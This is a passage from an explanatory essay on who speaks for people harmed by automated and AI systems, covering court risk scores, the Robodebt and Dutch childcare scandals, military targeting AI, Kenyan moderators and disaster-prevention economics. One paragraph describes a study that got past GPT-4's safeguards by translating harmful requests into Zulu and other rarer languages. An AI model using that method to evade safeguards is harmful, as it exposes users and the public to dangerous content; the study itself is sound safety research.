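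Courts also use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a hearing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one commercial risk score, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

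Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Police later rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the program flags 60 percent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it flags are later rearrested. In the first group it flags 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who are not rearrested, or 40 percent. In the second it flags 200 people, including 80 of the 800 who are not rearrested, or 10 percent. All three percentages can be equal across the groups only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rearrest rate. Rearrest rates also depend on where police patrol.

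Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had sentenced him partly on a score whose maker kept its workings secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence but ordered that judges receive written warnings about the score's limits. The court therefore gave defendants less help than the theory predicts.

In 2019 Idaho's conservative legislature required the makers of pretrial risk scores to open their data and methods to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The law cost the state little and did not stop anyone from using the scores, which may be why it passed. California passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk scores. Bail bond companies, which stood to lose their business, forced a referendum, and some civil rights groups opposed the scores as biased. In 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law. California defendants were spared a statewide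 algorithm largely because it threatened an industry's income, and poor defendants still have to find the money for bail.

### Two welfare scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a trial in 2015 and went online in 2016. It used arithmetic rather than AI, but it is the best-documented case of automation harming people on benefits. The program took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The program would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and conclude that the government had overpaid her. People had to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips from years before.

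In 2013 the Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefits, introduced a program that scored applications for risk. Foreign nationality raised the score, and officials who checked a flagged file could not see why the program had picked it. Separate anti-fraud teams targeted whole childcare agencies without using the program. The largest losses came from the tax office's reading of the law rather than from software. Under that reading, parents had to repay the entire benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes, and courts placed more than 1,000 of their children in care.

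| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 26,000 parents by the first estimate; the government has since recognised more than 40,000 | About 433,000 |
| Early official warning | National ombudsman, August 2017 | Tribunal rulings and ombudsman's report, 2017 |
| Harsh practice ended | October 2019 | November 2019 |
| Money for victims | €30,000 each, promised in December 2020 | Refunds from 2020, A$112 million in compensation in 2021, and A$475 million more agreed in 2025 |
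| What finally brought redress | Reporters, two members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry | A legal aid test case and a class action |

Most of these people could vote, so a lack of votes alone cannot explain what happened. Australian citizens must vote by law, and many of the Dutch parents were citizens with a second nationality. The reputation of benefit claimants explains more. In 2013 a Dutch television report on Bulgarian gangs who claimed benefits with false addresses caused an outcry, and the government responded with tougher checks on everyone. Australian ministers presented Robodebt as a way to catch cheats, and the government budgeted for more than A$1 billion from it. The governing coalition won the 2019 election while the scheme was running.

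The scheme also continued after people died. Jennifer Miller's son Rhys Cauzzo died by suicide in January 2017 after debt collectors had pursued him. The press reported his death that year, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. California had a chatbot law twenty months after the death of Sewell Setzer, who was fourteen. The two cases differ in many ways, but one difference is that a young man accused of owing the government money was easier to blame than a child.

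Governments need to check claims because fraud leaves them less money for other claimants. That justifies checks that find fraud, but not averaging, which produced debts that people did not owe, or a nationality score that officials could not question.

### What a claimant can do today

A newer system could make the same kind of mistake, and in North Carolina a claimant would have no special right to find out. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and read 49 policy documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina. State agencies must list their AI systems, monitor them and notify the people a system may affect, but the document requiring this notice expressly creates no enforceable right. Nothing in force gives a claimant an AI-specific way to challenge a decision or have it corrected.

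A July 2026 plan recommends disclosure in benefits cases by March 2027 and says that software will not make the final decision. Both are recommendations, and one council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Gaikwad and colleagues attribute the gap partly to capacity, because a governor can order a list of systems, while a right of complaint needs a statute and staff. They also find that the state's enacted and proposed penalties fall on individual offenders, professionals and developers. Victims of sexual deepfakes can already sue in the state.

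Under general law, anyone refused public assistance in North Carolina can still appeal to the county, then to the state and then to a court, and can read the case file. But a claimant who does not know that software played a part has little reason to ask about it. Protections in federal programmes have weakened. Guidance from 2024 told agencies to notify people and let them opt out of AI. Its 2025 replacement kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws mostly exempt states' own purchases of AI, so state legislatures would still be free to create the missing rights.

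### Who stood in for votes

The two scandals ended in opposite ways. Dutch judges mostly failed the parents. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and later apologised. In 2017 the ombudsman recommended compensation for about 230 families but could not order it. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pressing the parents' cases. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws took up the story in 2018, and members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten questioned ministers for months. An inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned four weeks later. Prime minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the next election.

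In Australia the ombudsman examined how the agency explained the debts it claimed, but did not settle whether they were lawful. A royal commission, which Labor set up after it won the 2022 election, found that officials had misled the ombudsman. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times in 2017 that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the rulings were not published. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, so the judge had nothing left to decide. The government conceded that such a debt was unlawful only in the next case, which Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato. The scheme would probably have lasted longer if no organisation had been prepared to find a second client.

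Other lawsuits succeeded sooner. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch program that combined government records to pick out people likely to commit benefit fraud. Privacy groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers had sued two years earlier. The court ruled that the state had disclosed too little about the program to justify its intrusion into private life, so the plaintiffs did not need to find a family it had harmed. In the same year Britain's Home Office abandoned a program that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, days before a migrants' charity was due to challenge it in court. In 2022, in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the EU's highest court ruled that governments may not use self-learning systems to screen airline passengers' records.

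American courts usually require a plaintiff who has suffered harm, but a case can succeed under general law. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. Legal aid lawyers won in 2018 because the state had not properly told the public about the change. State governments can also sue. A court order in October 2025 blocked a federal demand for personal data on millions of people who receive food aid, and in January 2026 the states asked the court to enforce the order, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Asks Court to Enforce Order Blocking Trump Administration’s Demands* (2026).

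Governments can be slow to admit and remedy their own software's errors even when the victims are popular. From 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office used faulty accounting software, called Horizon, that showed false shortfalls at local branches. Courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran the branches, many of whom were respected figures in their villages. The High Court found the software unreliable in 2019, but most convictions still stood when a television drama told the story in January 2024. Parliament overturned them by statute that May. The victims' popularity seems to have mattered once the whole country knew the story, when Parliament acted in less than five months.

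## People in other countries

Decisions about AI also affect people in other countries. Benefit claimants and undocumented migrants live under the government whose software causes them trouble, so a local court, reporter or charity can sometimes help them. People abroad, like the foreign disaster victims whom American television often ignored, have no political weight in the country making the decision except through other people's concern.

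Some foreigners can influence policy without a vote. A German carmaker can hire lobbyists in Washington, and Japan's government can bargain over trade. A woman who labels training data in Nairobi can do neither, and her own government may want the foreign company's business more than it wants to defend her.

### Costs that fall abroad

Officials answer to residents, and their methods of analysis often leave out everyone else. American agencies estimate the costs and benefits of a major regulation in dollars before issuing it, but according to *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change* (Rowell, 2015), they traditionally excluded all effects on foreigners.

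Climate rules became the exception, and the dispute was over the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage caused by one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Most of that damage happens outside the United States. The Obama administration counted all of it and arrived at about $43 a ton, according to Policy Interns' *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). The first Trump administration counted only damage within the country and also discounted future damage more heavily, which lowered the figure to between $3 and $5. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, compared the domestic and global figures at the same discount rate of 3 percent and found that they were about $7 and $50. A rule that costs companies $20 for each ton they avoid would be worth adopting at the global figure but not at the domestic one.

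The Biden administration went back to counting global damage in the social cost of carbon, which it set at $51 a ton, and its Environmental Protection Agency later proposed $190. Argus Media reported that in May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop using the measure except where the law requires it, and in those cases to count only domestic effects.

Supporters of the domestic figure think a government should judge its rules by what they do for its own people. The main argument for the global figure is reciprocity. The Congressional Research Service (2025) sets out this argument, along with doubts that other countries would fully reciprocate. Suppose each ton of carbon does $5 of damage in each of ten identical countries, and cutting a ton costs $20. A country that counts only its own $5 will not cut. If all ten cut one ton, each pays $20 and avoids $50 of damage.

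The same reasoning applies to some AI harms. Suppose that testing a new model for a dangerous flaw costs its developer $10 million and prevents an expected $4 million of harm at home and $30 million abroad. A rule requiring the test would fail a cost-benefit analysis that counted only domestic effects. Reciprocity is a good reason to count the $30 million if other countries also build models that could harm Americans. But the case for counting the suffering of content moderators in Kenya has to rest on fairness, since no American is likely to suffer in return.

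Many of the decisions that matter most to foreigners never go through such an analysis, because American rules on regulatory review exempt military and foreign affairs functions.

### A vote for everyone affected

Some philosophers would go further and give foreigners a vote. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The best-known defence is Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

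Goodin gives a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He doesn't limit the vote to people affected by the final decision because nobody can identify them until the vote is over, and the result depends on who voted. Four years later, in *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates the argument and accepts that it implies a single worldwide electorate that votes on everything. He thinks including people with no stake in a question does no harm, because they would vote at random and so not change the outcome.

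The main objection is that the principle was meant to set the boundaries of a democracy, and on Goodin's reading it abolishes them. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so the other 96 percent could outvote them on how to run American schools. Goodin's reply about random votes works only if people vote solely on their own interests, but many vote on religion or national feeling. He grants that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people feel so little for strangers.

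Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed a milder version in 2010, in which people's power over a decision is proportional to their stake in it. An Iranian family would have a large say in how the American army chooses targets near their home and none in American school budgets. Nobody has worked out how to measure such stakes, but the proposal identifies people a government should at least consult.

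### Choosing targets in war

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. If police also use an army's system, that use falls under the act. The preamble's reasons are that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and that international law is better suited to governing armed conflict. The act also lets European companies sell abroad the systems it bans at home, which Amnesty International criticised in 2024. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, also excludes national defence.

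International humanitarian law covers AI-supported strikes, so commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. But no regulator inspects the software beforehand, and the main investigator afterwards is usually the army that carried out the strike.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about a tenth of the time. If that error rate and the total are right, the program wrongly marked up to 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Nobody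 outside the military has published an examination of the program, so the public account relies on those interviews.

More is known about an American strike in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). American forces planned strikes in the war with the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and suggests targets. They hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

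American responsibility is fairly well established. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes a preliminary military finding that attributed the strike to the United States and to outdated targeting data. In May the American commander for the region said that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. The school stood on what had been part of a military base, and satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

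AI's role is less clear. Semafor's sources blame people who had not updated the records. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These accounts are compatible, because a program can recommend a target from an old record and an officer with hundreds of other targets to review can approve it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes this view, and argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into a strike faster and left less opportunity to verify it. Nobody can confirm that without the Pentagon's findings, which were still unpublished in late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed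 by AI* (2026).

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It had written to Washington three times and received no reply.

The children of Minab were identifiable victims, the cause was traceable, and newspapers around the world covered the deaths. When American teenagers died after talking to chatbots, the same conditions were enough for parents to get laws passed. But the Minab parents cannot vote in the United States, and American law bars claims against the government for combat or for injuries suffered abroad. Wars differ from consumer products in many other ways, including secrecy, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that sympathetic victims have much less influence on policy when nobody politicians have to answer speaks for them.

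President Trump and Vice President Vance both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterms, O'Connor reports. Voters can turn against a war for reasons unrelated to foreign civilians, such as fuel prices and American casualties, so these losses may not lead to more careful targeting. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so their suppliers do not build them.

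### Surveillance of everyone else

In early 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, demanded that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused on 26 February. It had already loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company's chief executive defended both prohibitions in a public letter, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and in the same paragraph supported AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

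OpenAI reached its own deal within days and then revised it. The new wording, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), forbids intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with data bought from commercial brokers. Foreigners gain some indirect protection because the Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate contract. But neither company's terms would stop the government from using AI to sort through the messages of foreigners abroad.

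Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, traces the omission to American law. The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches limits domestic spying, while statutes and presidential orders authorise intercepting foreigners' communications abroad. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, objects that companies and officials are settling the limits on surveillance in private negotiations when Congress should set them. He is right that voters have more control over Congress than over a contract, but foreigners cannot vote for Congress, which has made the same distinction between them and Americans for decades.

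The ban on autonomous weapons has no geographical limit, and most of the people such weapons might kill are foreigners. However, Amodei's main argument for the ban is that today's models are too unreliable, and he adds that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. Neither company's limits rule out software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's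 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Neither side proposed to limit foreign surveillance, so a final ruling will not protect foreigners' privacy.

Companies can choose to protect people abroad. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft employees protested, and the company opened an inquiry. In September it cut off some of the unit's services and said it did not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Reporters and Microsoft's own staff acted as proxies for the Palestinians, and no law obliged the company to listen to them.

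### Data workers in Kenya and elsewhere

Many of the people who label data for AI companies and remove harmful posts from platforms live in countries with low wages. In 2021 OpenAI hired an outsourcing company, Sama, whose staff in Nairobi labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture to train a filter to recognise them. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama said that the higher rate also covered its other costs. It had ended the contract early, in February 2022.

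Sama's staff also moderated Facebook posts. Daniel Motaung, a South African who lost his job there after he tried to organise his colleagues, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya in 2022. The next year more than 180 moderators brought a second case, over mass redundancies. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and let both cases continue. Three months later a court filing showed that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators.

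Neither case had reached a final judgment by the end of 2025. American moderators who had also developed trauma sued Facebook in 2018, and by May 2020 it had agreed to pay $52 million to a group of more than 11,000. They too worked for contractors, so outsourcing cannot explain the difference in outcomes. The Americans could bring a class action in Facebook's home state, where a court clearly had the power to make the company pay, while the Kenyans spent two years arguing about whether they could sue Meta at all.

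Kenya's government has not reliably represented its outsourced digital workers. President William Ruto wants the country to become a centre for this work. In 2024 Kenyan senators considered a bill that would have made the local contractor, rather than its foreign client, liable for workers' claims. That December Ruto told a public meeting that a change in the law would stop anyone from taking the companies to court again. He has reason to worry that Kenya could lose the work. Meta's contractor for African languages later used moderators in Ghana. By 2025 they were reporting similar distress, and lawyers were preparing new claims there.

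Workers have started to organise across borders. More than 150 moderators voted in Nairobi in 2023 to form a union, and in 2025 unions from several countries set up a global alliance. As Olson would expect, organising is hard, because the members are scattered, often on short contracts, and many have signed confidentiality agreements that make them afraid to describe their work.

### Countries without frontier developers

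Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, so most governments have no developer to inspect. They can still regulate products, as Italy did with the American chatbot Replika. That helps less against catastrophic risks, because keeping a chatbot off the domestic market doesn't stop someone abroad from using the same model to engineer a disease or launch a cyberattack that reaches the country. A Nigerian legislator worried about these risks could pass a law, but no frontier developer would have to obey it because none is in Nigeria.

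People in these countries may also get weaker protection from the products they do use. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into less common languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It gave harmful answers to 53 percent of the requests in Zulu and less than 1 percent in English. Trying each request in several of the rarer languages raised the figure to 79 percent. In 2025, however, Singapore's AI safety institute and its foreign partners tested two newer models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards outside English were only somewhat weaker.

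Reciprocity gives developers a motive to close this gap, because anyone can use a translation program to send a request in Zulu. Developers have less motive to provide help that only local users need, such as recognising that a Zulu-speaking teenager is suicidal.

A lawsuit in Kenya concerns the harm that can result when a company moderates a language badly. Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021 after Facebook posts named him and called for violence against him. His son Abrham says he reported the posts but Facebook did not remove them in time. He and others accuse Meta, Facebook's owner, of promoting hateful posts through its recommendation algorithm and employing too few moderators for Ethiopian languages. Meta says it has strict rules against incitement and has invested heavily in enforcing them in Ethiopia. In April 2025 Kenya's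 High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

### Who speaks for foreigners

Foreigners are best protected when their own government controls access to a market that companies are unwilling to lose. The EU's AI Act binds any company that sells an AI system in the Union, wherever the company is based. If running one worldwide version of a product is cheaper than running two, people far from Europe also get the European safeguards, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. But companies can easily vary software by country, and they sometimes keep a feature out of Europe, in which case a user in Kenya gains no protection.

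Europe has even won concessions on American spying. The EU's highest court struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and 2020 because Europeans had too little protection from surveillance there. To allow the transfers to continue, President Biden set up a body in 2022 to review complaints from people in approved countries, almost all of them European. Irion doubts that it offers much under the present administration and thinks the EU should demand the same safeguards for its citizens that Americans have. Kenyans have no similar agreement through which to seek better protection.

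Treaties could cover countries with small markets, but the military powers can decline to join them. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the five against. Separate negotiations in Geneva work by consensus, so one government can hold up an agreement that nearly all the others want.

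A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states had joined none of seven prominent international agreements and initiatives on AI, and only seven states had joined all of them. Several newer bodies are open to more people.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI, appointed in February 2026 | 40 experts who serve as individuals, at most two from any one country | Publishes a yearly summary of the evidence, without recommending policies |
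| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from July 2026 | Open to all 193 member states, and to companies, researchers and campaigners | Nothing binding; its chairs summarise the discussion |
| AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed its declaration | Voluntary commitments |
| Global Assembly on the climate, 2021 | 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world | Sent a declaration to that year's UN climate conference |
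| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Advice to Meta |

The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel's reports could still help a government that has no experts of its own to check a developer's claims about a model's dangers. But both UN bodies deal only with non-military AI, so the families in Minab could not take their case to either.

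The New Delhi summit was the first in its series held in a developing country. Its declaration is voluntary, which probably explains why both the United States and China endorsed it. Several AI companies also promised there to test their models better in more languages, but they did not agree to any penalty for failing to do so. Their promise is the most direct response so far to the problem found in the Zulu experiment.

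Unlike the other bodies, citizens' assemblies let ordinary people take part without their government's permission. That could matter to a Kenyan moderator whose president sides with the employers. Members of the climate assembly heard from experts and deliberated for weeks before writing their declaration. Nobody had to act on it, though, and a hundred people cannot represent eight billion on anything but the broadest questions. The organisers also choose the questions. Meta asked its participants how chatbots should behave, but not how much it should pay moderators.

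None of the bodies in the table can make a company pay anyone. Kenya's labour court can make Meta pay the moderators if it rules for them and Meta has assets the court can seize, so Motaung's lawsuit may give people abroad more political voice than any of the summits.

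## Future people and disasters that have not happened

Unlike a content moderator in Nairobi, people who will be born in 2100 cannot sue, strike or talk to a reporter today. In the formula for political weight, the share of them who are eligible to vote is zero, so their interests count only as far as living people care about them.

Future people's lack of a vote does not fully explain why governments neglect catastrophic risks. Human extinction would deprive future people of everything, but an AI disaster in 2035 would also kill people who vote now, and the missing votes of future people cannot explain why current voters let their governments ignore that risk. Voters may give politicians too little credit for preventing disasters of any kind. A commissioner for future generations would do little about that, and informing voters better would still leave future people without a vote.

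### Relief cheques and flood defences

Floods and storms offer the best evidence on whether voters reward prevention, because governments both prepare for them and pay for the damage. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data for almost every American county on federal spending, disaster damage and votes over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican does not distort the result, and they adjusted for the national swing at each election.

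From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Healy and Malhotra estimate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending brought no measurable gain in votes.

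Each dollar spent on preparedness nevertheless prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 over the lifetime of the project. The margin of error for the $7.37 estimate runs from roughly $1.60 to $13. That estimate is also an average for the projects that governments chose, and Healy and Malhotra expect that the best unfunded project would save somewhat less.

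Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for voters' indifference to preparedness spending. One was that the benefits arrive after politicians leave office, but projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others. Big projects did no better than small ones. Voters did reward relief that went straight to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not relief that paid for public work such as clearing debris. This may help explain their indifference, since preparedness projects such as flood walls don't pay individuals directly. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the preparedness projects.

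People support disaster prevention when they hear about it. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked about government priorities, 69 percent put prevention first and 20 percent put relief first. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had either raised disaster spending, paid for by higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to. Raising prevention spending increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. In a second survey in 2023, when the pandemic was less prominent, most respondents still put prevention first.

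People can praise prevention in a survey without giving anything up, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster. In an experiment reported in *Prevention or relief* (2026), Americans who read about a fictional town at risk of flooding also did not support relief more than prevention.

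These findings are consistent with those of Healy and Malhotra, who measured how people voted with the information they had. Survey respondents credit a hypothetical governor for preventing a flood because the survey tells them about it, but reporters seldom cover floods that real governors prevent. Legislators may also misjudge their voters. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief based on a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, which gives them little reason to publicise their preparations.

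*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers a less hopeful explanation. In its mathematical model, voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention but cannot see any politician's motives. Heavy spending against a distant threat might protect the public or enrich a favoured contractor. Fully rational voters then re-elect politicians who underspend and punish any who spend more. If this is right, publicity alone will not help, because voters also need somebody they trust to confirm that the money is well spent. The problem is severe for AI safety, since few voters can judge whether a test of a frontier model was worth doing.

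Even popular prevention programmes are easy to cancel. In 2018, overwhelming majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law creating federal grants, known as BRIC, to help communities prepare for disasters, and President Trump signed it. His second administration cancelled the grants in April 2025, and their legal status was unresolved until March 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

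### Disasters outside anyone's experience

Floods recur, so voters and officials have some chance to learn from them. *The tragedy of the uncommons*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), argues that rare catastrophes are a separate problem because they offer less chance to learn. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they can learn from the damage and agree on limits. Nobody can learn that way from an event that has never happened, or that would leave no survivors.

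Wiener names three causes of the neglect. The first is the "unavailability heuristic". People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and here they have none. The second is "mass numbing", in which people's concern does not keep pace with the number of possible victims. Some evidence for numbing comes from small donation experiments like those that later failed to replicate, so this part of his argument is less secure. The third is "underdeterrence", in which the threat of lawsuits or punishment is too weak. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that could do $5 trillion of damage. A court could recover at most a tenth of the damage from the company, so even a perfectly selfish and well-informed developer would take too little care.

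He also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more about familiar dangers. AI only partly fits this pattern. Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about extinction, but extinction moved fewer people to act than any other harm in the Social Change Lab's trial. The public may therefore share the experts' worry without acting on it.

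Wiener bases the case for early action on this inability to learn, not on uncertainty in general. A company unsure about a new toaster can sell it, watch for fires and recall it. That approach fails if the first serious accident could be the last. He adds that precautions can also create dangers. For example, a rule that slowed only the most careful AI developers could let careless ones take the lead.

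### What a small cut in risk is worth

American agencies routinely put a money value on preventing deaths, based on what people pay to avoid small risks or the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death. Several federal agencies use a figure close to this.

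Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million people in the United States, and a policy lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The policy saves 340,000 lives in expectation, worth about $4 trillion at $12 million each. This figure excludes people in other countries and everyone not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious version of this calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter that first appeared in 2023 and has since been updated. They consider a catastrophe that kills five billion of the world's nearly nine billion people, so each American has a five-in-nine chance of dying. They use the lowest of the Department of Transportation's values for a life and discount the benefit at 7 percent a year, as though all of it arrived after ten years.

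| Assumptions | Value of a cut of 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|
| All 340 million Americans would die; $12 million a life | $4.1 trillion |
| The same, discounted at 7 percent for ten years | $2.1 trillion |
| About five in nine would die; $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| The same, discounted at 7 percent for ten years | $646 billion |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion |

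Shulman and Thornley compare the $646 billion with a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to biological defences, such as protective equipment, vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water. At most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They think the whole list would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and more probably by 0.5. Assuming a reduction of 0.5 points, the department's main value for a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

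The weakest step in the argument is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk, which is a judgement. On the cautious assumptions, the measures are worth their cost if they cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at about 1.85 percent over the decade, based mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, so the measures would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk is a tenth as high, they would have to remove about a third, which is much harder to believe. The case for pandemic spending is stronger because, unlike AI disasters, Covid-sized pandemics have a historical record of about one a century, and preventing some of them would be enough to justify the spending.

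In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger comes within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP each year, provided the spending reduces the risk. Most versions of his fuller model justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, about $300 billion in the United States in 2025, even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, by comparison, describe $20 million in federal grants for AI safety research as a promising step.

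Jones notes in a draft of the paper that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent from Covid, and that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. But Covid was already killing people when governments acted, and the voters Healy and Malhotra studied also rewarded spending that came after the damage.

These calculations suggest that most of today's underspending has little to do with future people's lack of a vote. Governments could spend far more and still be serving only the people who elect them. The calculations do not show that any particular programme would work, and a government may reasonably want evidence of that before spending $300 billion a year.

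### Where future votes would change the answer

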